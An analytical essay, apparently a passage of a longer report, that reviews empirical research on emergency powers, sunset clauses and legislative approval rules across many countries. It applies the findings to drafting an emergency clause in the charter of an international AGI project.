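Lührmann and Rooney add that democracy later collapsed in 86% of the cases where a serious decline coincided with an emergency. Declines that begin without an emergency often end in collapse too, so the figure means little without their collapse rate for comparison.

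### Cause or symptom

The 2019 paper's title compares an emergency to a fever, which can be a sign of illness and can also make the patient worse. These two roles are hard to separate statistically. In an invented example, a democracy has a 6% chance of declining in a troubled year and a 1% chance in a calm year, whether or not it declares an emergency.

| Type of year | Years under an emergency | Declines | Years without one | Declines |
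|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled | 800 | 48 | 1,200 | 72 |
| Calm | 1,200 | 12 | 6,800 | 68 |
| All | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 8,000 | 140 (1.75%) |

Emergencies do no harm in this example, but decline is still 71% more likely under one because troubled countries declare more of them. If researchers could measure trouble perfectly and control for it, the difference would disappear. Lührmann and Rooney's controls must remove some of this bias, but nobody has a good measure of how much a president wants to stay in power, and that wish could lead to both the emergency and the decline.

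Comparing emergencies by what set them off is a partial test of whether emergency powers themselves do the harm. Natural disasters strike healthy and unhealthy democracies alike, so if the powers were harmful in themselves, emergencies declared after disasters should also lead to decline. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that emergencies declared after natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, while those declared over domestic man-made events were. This suggests that much of the 75% reflects trouble that already existed. Bjørnskov and Voigt's finding that governments are more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil when the economy is also in crisis supports this reading.

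Emergency powers could still contribute to abuse despite this comparison. A riot gives a government a much better excuse to arrest its opponents than a flood does, so the same powers could be dangerous after a riot even if they are harmless after a flood. Peltz also found abuse less likely where the high court was independent, where opposition parties could investigate the government, and where the emergency provisions had certain designs. That last finding would be harder to explain if emergencies were only a symptom. A crisis in an AGI project would nearly always be man-made, so it would belong to the more dangerous group.

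Case studies can show the mechanism more clearly than a regression. *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026), published by the Israel Democracy Institute in March, examined South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. All five had been democracies for at least 15 consecutive years before their democratic decline began. Governments there used formal emergency powers and other laws that gave them similar powers, and they described ordinary political aims as urgent and necessary.

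The two researchers chose only countries that had declined, so their report cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies intact and that a regime can change without one. But the report does show that a count of formal declarations misses governments that rule by decree under another name, so Lührmann and Rooney may have classed some of the most dangerous years as normal.

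Counting declarations also gives nationwide martial law the same weight as an emergency in one flooded province. *EmPower Data* (Stewart 2024) separates martial law from other emergencies between 1995 and 2022 and, where possible, records where each declaration applied. A 2026 article by Stewart introduces the dataset, which researchers could use to test whether the 75% comes mainly from the most drastic declarations.

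### Measuring what a constitution allows

Lührmann and Rooney study what happens once an emergency exists. To test whether the wording of a clause matters, researchers first have to score constitutions numerically. Bjørnskov and Voigt's Index of Emergency Powers scores six features of a constitution from 0 to 1, with higher scores for rules that favour the executive.

| Feature | Part of the index | Matching choice in a fast-track clause |
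|---|---|---|
| Who may declare an emergency? | Cost | Who declares the emergency? |
| Who else must consent? | Cost | Who declares the emergency? |
| How many grounds justify it? | Cost | Who declares the emergency, and by what test? |
| May the executive dissolve parliament? | Benefit | What can the power never touch? |
| May it suspend basic rights? | Benefit | What does the power cover? |
| May it seize property and censor the media? | Benefit | What does the power cover? |

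The cost score is the average of the first three features, and the benefit score is the average of the last three. Despite its name, a high cost score means that an emergency is easy to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt usually keep the two scores separate, which is useful because clauses with quite different dangers can have the same overall average. For example, a clause that lets a president declare an emergency alone on almost any ground but grants only one of the three benefits might score 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. A clause that requires wide consent but then grants all three benefits might score 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Both average 0.67.

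The index has no score for when the power ends or who reviews its use, so studies based on it cannot test sunset clauses or default rules. Some constitutions also contain little to code. *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (Horváth, 2025) compares forty constitutions and finds that many regulate emergencies in some detail while others almost ignore the subject. Silence might mean that a government has no special powers, or that nobody has limited them.

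Bjørnskov and Voigt used a larger set of 31 variables in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* to sort 351 constitutions, including defunct ones, into six clusters with similar rules. Rooney (2019) built a separate dataset of the formal emergency rules of all democracies from 1800 to 2012 in *Emergency powers in democratic states*. Rooney's dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, examined 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments, and argued that emergency powers give leaders a reason to invite the crises that allow their use. In an AGI project, for example, the member who would control the emergency body might let a dispute with a rival get worse until the fast-track clause applied.

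In a simple comparison, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies, usually under ordinary statutes, significantly more often than countries with them. This runs against the worry, shared by Ackerman and by Tribe and Gudridge, that formal emergency powers tempt governments to declare more emergencies. But only about one country in ten lacks such provisions, so the group is small and may be unusual in other ways. Among countries with provisions, those that made declaring an emergency easier declared more of them after natural disasters, but not clearly more during political turmoil. This may be because a leader who feels threatened will declare an emergency even when many people must approve it.

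### Emergency powers and deaths in natural disasters

The main argument for emergency powers is that they help a government to save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, tested this on natural disasters, which governments don't cause and which nearly everyone wants them to handle well. Their data cover up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. They included a year only if disasters had affected at least one person in a thousand, which left 1,511 observations. In simplified form, their equation is

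ln(deaths) = α + β ln(people affected) + γ(index scores) + other factors.

The other factors include the previous year's deaths, population, income, form of government and region. If emergency powers save lives, γ should be negative for the benefit score. Bjørnskov and Voigt estimated it at +0.81, with a standard error of 0.30. The benefit score has a standard deviation of 0.18 across countries, so a country scoring one standard deviation higher would have about 16% more deaths (95% confidence interval about 4% to 29%) in disasters that affected the same number of people. The cost score had no clear effect. When Bjørnskov and Voigt tested the six features separately, the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the result.

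They had expected emergency powers to help, and their preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power, as Rafael Trujillo did after a hurricane in the Dominican Republic. In support, they found that larger disasters led to more regulation and government spending in countries with high benefit scores, where civil conflict was also more common. They also suggest that an executive with wide discretion may hinder private relief.

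The result did not depend on whether the government had declared an emergency, which weakens this explanation, since a president can hardly misuse powers that nobody has activated. Some governments may behave as if an emergency existed without declaring one. But the result would look much the same if badly run countries tended to write permissive constitutions and also had unsafe buildings and slow ambulances. Controls for income and form of government capture only part of this, and since constitutions seldom change, most of the evidence comes from comparing one country with another. Bjørnskov and Voigt found almost no correlation between how disaster-prone a country is and how much power it gives its executive. That makes it less likely that disasters shaped the constitutions, but it doesn't rule out bad government as a common cause.

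They also claim, with even weaker support, that basic rights suffer more where an emergency is easy to declare, especially after large disasters. Their relevant estimates for both rights indices are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Earlier studies that they cite have mixed findings. Davenport found less repression in countries whose constitutions mention emergencies, while Keith and Poe found more abuses where the provisions constrained the executive more tightly.

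The disaster study does put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes a stronger executive will handle a crisis better. Bjørnskov and Voigt's research on terrorism raises the same doubt about security threats, because countries under a state of emergency went on to suffer more attacks, along with more repression. Here, too, the causation could run the other way, because a government that faces a long terrorist campaign has more reason to declare an emergency.

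### Why extra approvals go with more unlawful emergencies

Schmitt doubted that officials would obey limits on an emergency power when it mattered. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, checked 853 declarations against the constitutions in force. In 115 cases (13.5%), they judged that the government had violated the constitution by declaring the emergency unlawfully, breaking the constitution's rules while it lasted, or prolonging it beyond the permitted time. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to more violations than natural disasters did.

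So most governments followed their constitutions, at least formally. This counts against the strongest reading of Schmitt. However, permissive constitutions are easy to obey, and a lawful emergency can still do great damage, as Germany's Enabling Act did.

Emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, which is awkward for anyone who wants more safeguards. One possible reason is that a president who expects the second chamber to refuse may skip the vote or act before it can meet. Having broken one rule, the president may then see less point in keeping the others.

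Extra rules would also produce more violations even if governments behaved no worse. Suppose a government has a 5% chance of ignoring any required approval. With one approval, 5% of emergencies are unlawful. With two independent approvals, 9.75% are unlawful (1 − 0.95²).

A second chamber could even reduce abuse while making the statistics look worse, because the data contain only emergencies that governments declared. Imagine 100 crises in which a government would like emergency powers. If it needs only one approval, it declares 90 emergencies lawfully and 10 unlawfully. If a second chamber must also approve, the government is persuaded to drop 40 of them, leaving 52 lawful and 8 unlawful. The number of unlawful emergencies falls, but their share rises from 10% to 13.3%.

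To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which rules each government broke and how often it considered declaring an emergency but decided against it. If the extra violations were mostly skipped votes in the second chamber, that would fit both evasion and the fact that more rules create more ways to break them. If governments also held more people illegally or overran more deadlines, evasion would be the better explanation.

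Bjørnskov and colleagues also separately examined 97 emergencies that governments had declared in response to domestic events. Unlawful conduct was more common in countries with two legislative chambers, during recessions, and where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency. The number of rules doesn't easily explain the last result, because a longer list of grounds leaves a government fewer ways to declare an emergency unlawfully. Perhaps governments that intend to make free use of emergency powers write long lists, or officials come to think of emergencies as routine when the list is long. But 97 cases is a small sample for judging so many influences at once, since even if a third were unlawful, there would be only about 32 violations.

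For an AGI project, this evidence is a reason to make required approvals quick and hard to skip, but it doesn't show that the project should have fewer of them. If a second panel could vote remotely within hours, and the datacentre operators could not carry out an emergency order without its signature, the panel would be much harder to bypass than a chamber that takes a week to assemble.

### Emergency measures during Covid-19

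The pandemic gave researchers something close to an experiment, because almost every government faced the same threat within a few months. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared an emergency by 10 May 2020, and then examined day by day which governments did so.

Governments with a higher benefit score were much more likely to declare an emergency, while the cost score had no clear effect. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments acted to gain power and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but their own estimates contradict the second claim. The odds that a government would declare an emergency on a given day tended to roughly double with each doubling of recorded infections, about the same increase as for a rise of 0.1 in the benefit score. The number of hospital beds made no clear difference,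 which counts against the official argument that emergencies were needed to protect hospitals. The effect of the benefit score also fits a more charitable explanation, that a government has little reason to declare an emergency that gives it no useful powers.

The researchers also divided governments by how far they could rule by decree without an emergency. The table gives the share of democracies that declared an emergency.

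| Benefits of an emergency | Weak decree powers | Strong decree powers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79% | 41% |
| High | 79% | 60% |

Democracies with strong decree powers had less need to declare a formal emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees instead of declaring one. The pattern among autocracies was less consistent. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023) confirms that a study can miss a lot by looking only at constitutions. Of 47 jurisdictions, 14 declared no emergency, 19 declared one only under a statute, and 14 used their constitution, alone or with a statute. Careful limits on a fast-track clause would likewise do little good if the project's director could get the same result under routine powers.

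The evidence on how governments used their new powers is mixed. Bjørnskov and Voigt counted 132 actions against journalists, such as arrests and laws against "fake news". Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to take them than other governments. But among autocracies, 52% of those with high benefit scores arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those with low scores. Ginsburg and Versteeg, whom Bjørnskov and Voigt cite as opponents, argue that legislatures, courts and regional governments did restrain national leaders during the pandemic.

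Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, studied how governments' responses to the pandemic violated democratic standards, rather than counting declarations. In an earlier working paper, the same four researchers concluded that concern for human life did not justify such violations. If so, violating democratic standards did not save more lives.

*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reversed an earlier result. It found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that both a better rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk. Many democratic governments may have panicked, but countries with a strong rule of law also have courts and newspapers that expose violations, and governments with few legal limits have few to break. An AGI project with active reviewers could therefore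 record more violations than one that nobody reviews, so project members should not treat a clean record as proof of safety.

### From many states to one charter

The 75% figure is not enough to estimate the risk of capture in an AGI project, because it is a relative increase over a starting risk that nobody knows. If the starting risk were 1% a year, an emergency would raise it to 1.75%, and if it were 20%, to 35%. The 75% increase might not apply to an AGI project either, since it averages over countries where even a ruler with emergency powers still needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

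Comparisons between states with different emergency clauses also capture other differences between their political systems. A country with a narrow clause may also have strong courts, a free press and opposition parties that expect to govern one day, and a charter that copied the clause would gain none of these. Studies of the same country before and after it amended its emergency rules would better isolate the effect of the wording. The amendments that Rooney collected could be used for such studies, although countries often rewrite these rules during upheavals that make the effect hard to isolate.

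The studies also don't settle whether emergency powers stay expanded after a crisis or return to their earlier level. Bjørnskov and Voigt list the number of years that countries take to return to normal as a question for future research. These datasets contain almost nothing to help a drafter choose between a 30-day and a 90-day sunset clause, or decide what happens if a reviewer misses a deadline.

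The studies are more helpful for deciding where to concentrate limited bargaining effort. In both the disaster study and the Covid-19 study, the powers an emergency gave the executive predicted the outcome, while the difficulty of declaring one did not. This is modest evidence for narrowing what a fast-track clause allows before requiring more signatures to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend the same for states, and would keep the power to suspend rights to a minimum. But a state with a narrow emergency clause can still fall back on its police, hospitals and ordinary laws. If the founders of an AGI project allowed only three emergency measures and a crisis called for a fourth, they would need either an ordinary vote fast enough to approve it or a director willing to break the charter.

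## The record of sunset clauses

Cross-country datasets have little data on how emergency powers end, so the evidence on sunset clauses comes from histories of particular laws and a few studies that count renewals. The four-year limit in Hitler's Enabling Act is a poor test of sunset clauses because the Reichstag that renewed it had no opposition members left. Countries that still hold competitive elections provide a fairer test.

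### How a sunset clause works

As Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, point out, most sunset clauses provide a way to keep the power as well as a date on which it ends. There are three main variants:

- *Renewal by the holder.* The power continues if the executive that holds it gives notice. Anyone who objects has to act to stop it.
- *Renewal by a majority.* The power lapses unless a legislature or another reviewing body votes to extend it. The vote concerns only the extension, so it can be over in an hour.
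- *Expiry that only a new law can undo.* Anyone who wants to keep the power has to pass a fresh statute. In the US, that takes both chambers of Congress and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto.

Small differences in procedure can determine whether a power continues or lapses when Parliament does nothing. When a British minister makes an order to extend a power under the "negative" procedure, the order becomes law unless one of the two Houses of Parliament objects. Under the "affirmative" procedure, the order fails unless both Houses approve it.

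Sunset clauses can also help a power get enacted in the first place. Legislators who would refuse a permanent power may accept a temporary one, especially when they have little time to study it. Britain's Coronavirus Bill passed in about four days in 2020, and Scotland's passed in one. Molloy and colleagues quote two legal scholars, Kouroutakis and Ranchordás, who call sunset clauses a "clever political trap" because the promise of expiry wins votes for powers that then stay. A founder of an AGI project who would accept an emergency power for one year but not for five should therefore ask how likely renewal is before voting for it.

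### Renewal by the holder: US national emergencies

In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The act ended the powers that rested on the old declarations within two years and limited each new emergency to one year. But the president can extend an emergency for another year without anyone's approval by publishing a notice in the 90 days before it expires.

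President Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since Carter has renewed the emergency. In their renewal notices, they say that relations have not returned to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out the 1981 agreements. By early 2025 more than forty national emergencies were in force, about half of those declared under the act. Most support economic sanctions, so many are in effect tools of long-term foreign policy.

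The 1976 act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber but no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar power in *INS v. Chadha*. The government had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives had voted to reverse that decision. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. In 1985 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

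A president can now keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 of the 100 senators, or 146 of the 435 representatives. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of two-thirds. The act also requires each chamber to consider every six months whether an emergency should end, but Congress ignored this duty for more than forty years. In April 2023 President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, but he had already planned to end it the following month.

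The same design would be even weaker in Forethought's project. Suppose the US held the emergency power and could renew it by notice, while the other founders could end it only through a major decision. The US can block any major decision, so the others could not end the emergency even if they all agreed.

### Renewal by a majority: Britain and El Salvador

In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. It would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament kept renewing it and passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The Labour Party voted against renewal for much of its time in opposition, but after returning to office it replaced the temporary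 acts with the permanent Terrorism Act 2000. The new act dropped the power to ban people from Great Britain but applied to many more kinds of terrorism.

Renewal debates in Britain have often been thin. Molloy and colleagues collect some examples:

- In 2003 only four members of the House of Lords spoke on whether to renew the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. One was the minister who had proposed the renewal.
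- In 2006 only 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects without a criminal conviction.
- A Commons committee later spent 32 minutes on whether to keep the system that replaced control orders for another five years.

More time would not have helped much without better information. Emily Berman, whose study Molloy and colleagues quote, examined debates on counter-terrorism laws in the US Congress and found that members still relied on incomplete and sometimes misleading information. She partly blames Congress for this, because it did not ask for more. Her finding weakens one of the main arguments for sunset clauses, that legislators will know more by the expiry date than they did in the crisis.

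El Salvador's legislature votes far more often. Gangs killed 87 people in three days in March 2022, and on 27 March the Legislative Assembly approved a state of exception that let the police hold suspects for 15 days before a judge saw them. Each extension lasts about 30 days. The 55th passed with 57 votes (News Millenium, *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción*, 2026), as did the 56th (Diario Co Latino, *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción*, 2026). The 57th runs until 27 December 2026 (Diario Co Latino, *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción*, 2026). The Assembly has 60 seats, so 57 votes is a 95% majority, which would meet even the highest threshold in Ackerman's scheme of rising majorities.

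The case for renewal rests on the fall in crime. News Millenium credits the emergency with 1,212 days without a homicide, out of about 1,640, and compares today's low homicide rate with 106.3 per 100,000 in 2015. The fall is real, but most of it happened before the emergency, as the rate was already down to about 18 by 2021. Low crime is also an awkward reason to extend an emergency, because if a rise in killings would justify renewal too, no result can show that the emergency is over.

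A short term does little to limit an emergency power if each renewal vote is certain to pass. Suppose each term lasts T days and each renewal vote has the same independent chance, q, of ending the power. The power then lasts T/q days on average. With 30-day terms and a 2% chance of refusal, it lasts 1,500 days, or about four years. With one-year terms and a 50% chance of refusal, it lasts two years. Real votes are not independent, because the same people cast them each time. Even so, a drafter who has to choose should usually accept a longer term to get a less predictable vote.

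### Expiry that needs a new law: the PATRIOT Act and France

Sixteen sections of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress made 14 permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two new expiry dates. Those two covered "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and court orders for business records. Congress later renewed both several times, together with a 2004 provision on "lone wolf" suspects who have no known link to a foreign group.

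All three powers lapsed on 15 March 2020. That spring each chamber passed a longer renewal by a wide margin, but they never agreed on a single text, and President Trump, who was angry about surveillance of one of his campaign advisers, threatened a veto. If the powers had continued until Congress ended them, the same disagreement would have left them in force.

The deadline had already made a difference in 2015. Two years earlier, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed that the government was using the business-records section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The section lapsed for about a day in June 2015, and Congress revived it only in a law that banned bulk collection. A study that counted this as just another renewal would miss the ban. John Finn, a political scientist whom Molloy and colleagues cite, argues that researchers should judge a sunset clause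 partly by whether it makes legislators reconsider.

France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. The government could declare it alone for 12 days, and any extension required a new statute. Parliament passed six. On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and Parliament extended the emergency for another six months. Leaders have a reason to keep extending emergency powers, since they can expect blame if they give one up just before an attack and rarely suffer for keeping one a year too long.

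The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, after nearly two years, but a law passed two days earlier had moved versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, close places of worship and set up security zones, and could search homes with a judge's permission. These measures had their own sunset date at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them once and then made them permanent in July 2021. The government did lose some powers and accept more supervision by judges, so the rollback was partial, though a list of emergencies by start and end date would record it as complete.

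### Hungary since 2020

Hungary's government first declared a "state of danger" over Covid-19 on 11 March 2020. *Government by Decree* (Horváth 2026) explains that emergency decrees at the time lapsed after 15 days unless parliament allowed the government to extend them. The government obtained permission to extend all its decrees, including those it had not yet written, until the emergency ended, and it also decided when that would be. It lifted the emergency in June 2020, declared a new one in November, and kept it in force in early 2022 after removing most restrictions.

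In May 2022 Hungary's parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could justify a state of danger. The government declared one over the war in Ukraine the same day, a week before the Covid-19 emergency ended. New rules from November 2022 limited a state of danger to 30 days unless parliament authorised an extension. The governing party, Fidesz, and its ally had two-thirds of the seats, and parliament granted extensions of about six months at a time. Horváth counted 1,081 emergency decrees up to the end of 2024, about a third of all government decrees in the period. More than a hundred had no visible connection with the pandemic or the war.

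The rules became stricter again just before the government lost power. From 1 January 2026 parliament had to authorise the use of these powers by a two-thirds majority and for a fixed period, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary to tighten emergency powers as constitutional changes take effect*. In February the government issued a decree that stopped court challenges by Budapest and other municipalities to a levy. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) calls the two-thirds requirement largely illusory because the government already had that majority.

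Parliament last extended the emergency in October 2025, keeping it in force through the April election (Telex, *Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May*, 2025). Péter Magyar's Tisza party then won 141 of the 199 seats (Wahl, *Hungary*, 2026). Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency to 31 May to give him time to adjust the law, but it did not (Diplomacy & Trade, *War-Related State of Emergency Ends After 4 Years*, 2026). At its first session, on 9 May, the new parliament voted 190 to six to turn the emergency decrees into ordinary law (XpatLoop, *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues*, 2026). The emergency lapsed a few days later.

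The government therefore lost the power to override statutes by new emergency decrees, but the rules it had already made survived. Magyar reasonably argued that letting them all lapse at once would have left gaps in the law. Parliament can now amend the rules in the usual way. The sunset date ended the emergency only because Tisza, which had enough seats to authorise another extension, chose not to.

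Tisza made a different choice about a separate emergency over mass immigration, which has applied nationwide since March 2016. It was due to lapse on 7 September 2026, but the new government extended it to 31 December, Windisch (2026) reports in *Magyar Péter*. Magyar argued that even a small legal change could open gaps in the border within days, and that the government needed the rest of the year to write rules that would satisfy EU law and end a fine of €1 million a day. The Israel Democracy Institute notes that this kind of emergency rests on an ordinary statute and needs no specific approval from parliament. The government could therefore extend it alone, whereas the emergency it dropped needed a vote. That difference probably doesn't explain the choice, because Tisza would have won the vote. Strict border rules are popular in Hungary, and Magyar had promised to end government by decree.

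### Powers that lapsed

Canada's Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001 let judges compel people to answer questions about terrorism and let the police make preventive arrests. These powers would lapse in early 2007 unless both chambers of parliament voted to keep them. The Conservative government wanted an extension but had only a minority of seats, and in February 2007 the House of Commons refused by 159 votes to 124. The police had hardly used either power. The Conservatives won a majority in 2011, and parliament restored both powers in 2013.

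In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2006 let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days without charge. The limit would fall back to 14 days unless ministers made an order at least once a year and both Houses approved it. Parliament kept approving the orders. In July 2010 a new coalition government asked for only six more months, and Parliament agreed. The government then decided not to propose another order, so the 28-day limit lapsed in January 2011. It did not need a repeal bill, which might have taken months and exposed the government to accusations of being soft on terrorism.

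The Coronavirus Act 2020 had a two-year limit, and ministers could end parts of it earlier or extend them. Every six months, the House of Commons voted on whether the act's temporary provisions should continue. A defeat would have forced ministers to end them within 21 days. The House approved them in all three votes, and spent about 90 minutes on the first debate. Most of what remained of the act expired in March 2022. Ministers extended a few provisions for some months, and Parliament made others permanent, including wider use of video links in court.

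When the act expired, the government kept the law it had mainly used to impose England's lockdowns, a public health act of 1984 that has no sunset date and remains in force. Many people also wanted the lockdown rules to end, because they restricted nearly everyone, including the government's own voters and members of parliament. Anti-terrorism powers, by contrast, mostly burden a small number of suspects. Suspending vetoes in an AGI project would burden only the founders who disagreed with the emergency body, so the suspension would be politically easier to continue than a lockdown.

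### How often powers expire

Finn concluded from an international study that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire. Research on ordinary legislation is only slightly more encouraging. American reformers promoted sunset laws in the 1970s to make legislators review government agencies. The thesis *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* finds that legislators rubber-stamped most extensions. A survey cited by Molloy and colleagues found that twelve US states had given up their sunset reviews by 1990, partly because the reviews were expensive and attracted heavy lobbying.

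Better-designed sunset laws had more effect. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study of US states by Jones and Quandt. Sunsets on whole agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, while sunsets on individual rules helped only if legislators reviewed the rules seriously and the rules lapsed unless renewed. Closing a licensing board doesn't raise fears of an attack, as ending an emergency power can, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to emergencies. The finding about lapsing by default is more likely to apply to emergencies, because inaction is common in every legislature.

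Gersen, a law professor who used the American laws passed after September 2001 as a case study, accepts that temporary legislation can have harmful political effects but thinks it should be the normal choice in certain fields. Evidence for any such judgment is limited. Bar-Siman-Tov, who carried out one of the larger studies of temporary laws, notes that few researchers have examined their use in practice.

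The published record also probably exaggerates how often powers survive, because a power that lapses gives journalists and scholars little to write about. In an invented example, 60 of 100 temporary powers lapse on time and governments renew the other 40. If researchers write about one in 20 of the lapsed powers and half of the renewed ones, the literature will cover three lapses and 20 renewals. A reader would conclude that governments renew 87% of temporary powers, when the true figure is 40%.

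Counting renewal votes instead of powers creates another distortion. El Salvador's emergency alone accounts for 57 renewals. If 57 other emergencies had each lapsed on their first expiry date, half of the 114 decisions would be renewals, even though 57 of the 58 emergencies had ended on time. To avoid both problems, a researcher would have to list every temporary power when the legislature created it and follow each one to its end.

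### Who controlled the renewal

The cases above were chosen for their detail, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate. But they differ in whether the holder of the power could renew it alone.

| Power | What renewal required | Did the holder control that step? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency over Iran | A yearly notice from the president | Yes | Renewed by every president since 1979 |
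| El Salvador's state of exception | A vote about every 30 days | Yes | 57 extensions |
| France's emergency of 2015 | A new statute | No, but it had broad support | Ended in 2017, with its main powers in ordinary law |
| Hungary's emergency over Ukraine | Parliament's authorisation | Yes | Lapsed after a change of government, with its decrees in ordinary law |
| Three US surveillance powers | A new statute | No | Lapsed in 2020 |
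| Canada's anti-terrorism powers | A vote in both chambers | No | Lapsed in 2007, returned in 2013 |
| Britain's 28-day detention | An order and a vote in both Houses | Yes | Lapsed in 2011 after a change of government |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act | Regulations made by ministers | Largely | Mostly lapsed by 2022 |

In Britain and Hungary, governments that controlled renewal let powers lapse because they no longer wanted them. The sunset clause made this easier but did not force anyone to give up power. In the US, the president opposed the renewal that Congress was considering. Only the Canadian clause clearly took powers away from a government that still wanted them, and that government regained them once it had a majority.

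A sunset date therefore restrains a holder that wants to keep its power mainly when the power lapses by default and renewal requires votes the holder does not control. If the US held the emergency power in an AGI project, renewal by a simple majority of votes by equity would not meet the second condition, since the US holds that majority by itself. The charter could instead exclude the holder from the renewal vote and require the consent of five of the other eight founders, so that a tie would end the power. Five of them might still be close allies of the US, but the US would have to persuade them at each renewal.

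The charter would also need separate expiry rules for the emergency body's power and for the measures it had taken. France and Hungary ended their emergencies but kept many of the emergency rules, and Hungary did so with a single vote on all the decrees. If the emergency body changed who could access the model weights, for instance, the founders could require that change to expire on its own date unless they approved it separately. They would then not have to choose between keeping every emergency measure and losing them all at once.

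## Legislative approval and court review after the fact

Besides setting expiry dates, many constitutions require or allow the legislature to vote on an emergency soon after it begins, and let courts decide later whether it was lawful. By then the executive has acted, so legislatures and courts cannot prevent the first measures, although they may be able to stop or reverse them.

### What happens when nobody votes

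Legislative review after the fact has three basic designs:

- *Approval required.* The power lapses after a deadline unless the legislature votes to keep it.
- *Disapproval required.* The power continues unless the legislature votes to end it, as the Reichstag did in July 1930.
- *Forgiveness.* The official has no emergency power, breaks the law openly and asks the legislature to legalise the act or excuse it, as in Gross's proposal.

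Approval and disapproval rules usually give the same result when a clear majority votes. The default rule matters when the reviewing body is divided or silent.

| What the reviewing body does | Approval required | Disapproval required | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the emergency | Power continues | Power continues | The official is safe |
| Votes against it | Power ends | Power ends | The official can be punished |
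| Splits, so no motion passes | Power ends | Power continues | The act stays unlawful |
| Cannot meet, or never votes | Power ends at the deadline | Power continues | The act stays unlawful, but somebody must enforce the law |

Suppose an AGI project has nine founders with one vote each, and any motion needs six votes to pass. Under an approval rule, the emergency body needs six founders to vote for its action. Under a disapproval rule, the action stands unless six founders vote against it, so the body needs only four who support it, abstain or cannot be reached.

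A default rule mainly determines which mistake the members risk. If each of the nine founders has an independent 80% chance of being reachable, there is a 9% chance that fewer than six can vote. An emergency that all nine oppose would then continue under a disapproval rule, and one that all nine support would lapse under an approval rule. If the crisis disrupts communications and each founder's chance of being reachable falls to 60%, the chance that fewer than six can vote rises to 52%. Members can usually correct a mistaken lapse by declaring the emergency again, but they may be unable to correct a mistaken continuation if the holder of the emergency powers has used the time to take control. That favours an approval rule, except when even a short lapse could be disastrous.

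The default also affects how a leader treats the reviewers. A leader who needs no approval gains by keeping the legislature closed, while one who needs approval has to let it meet but gains by removing opponents from it.

### Lincoln and Congress in 1861

Southern forces attacked Fort Sumter on 12 April 1861, while Congress was out of session. Three days later President Abraham Lincoln called up 75,000 militiamen and summoned Congress for 4 July, 80 days away. In the meantime he blockaded Southern ports and enlarged the regular army and navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise them. On 27 April he authorised the army to suspend habeas corpus along the route between Philadelphia and Washington.

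Lincoln's message to Congress on 4 July only partly fits Gross's model. He said he had taken the military steps, "whether strictly legal or not", because the public demanded them and they seemed necessary, and that he trusted Congress to ratify them. But he defended the suspension of habeas corpus as lawful, since the Constitution does not specify who may order it.

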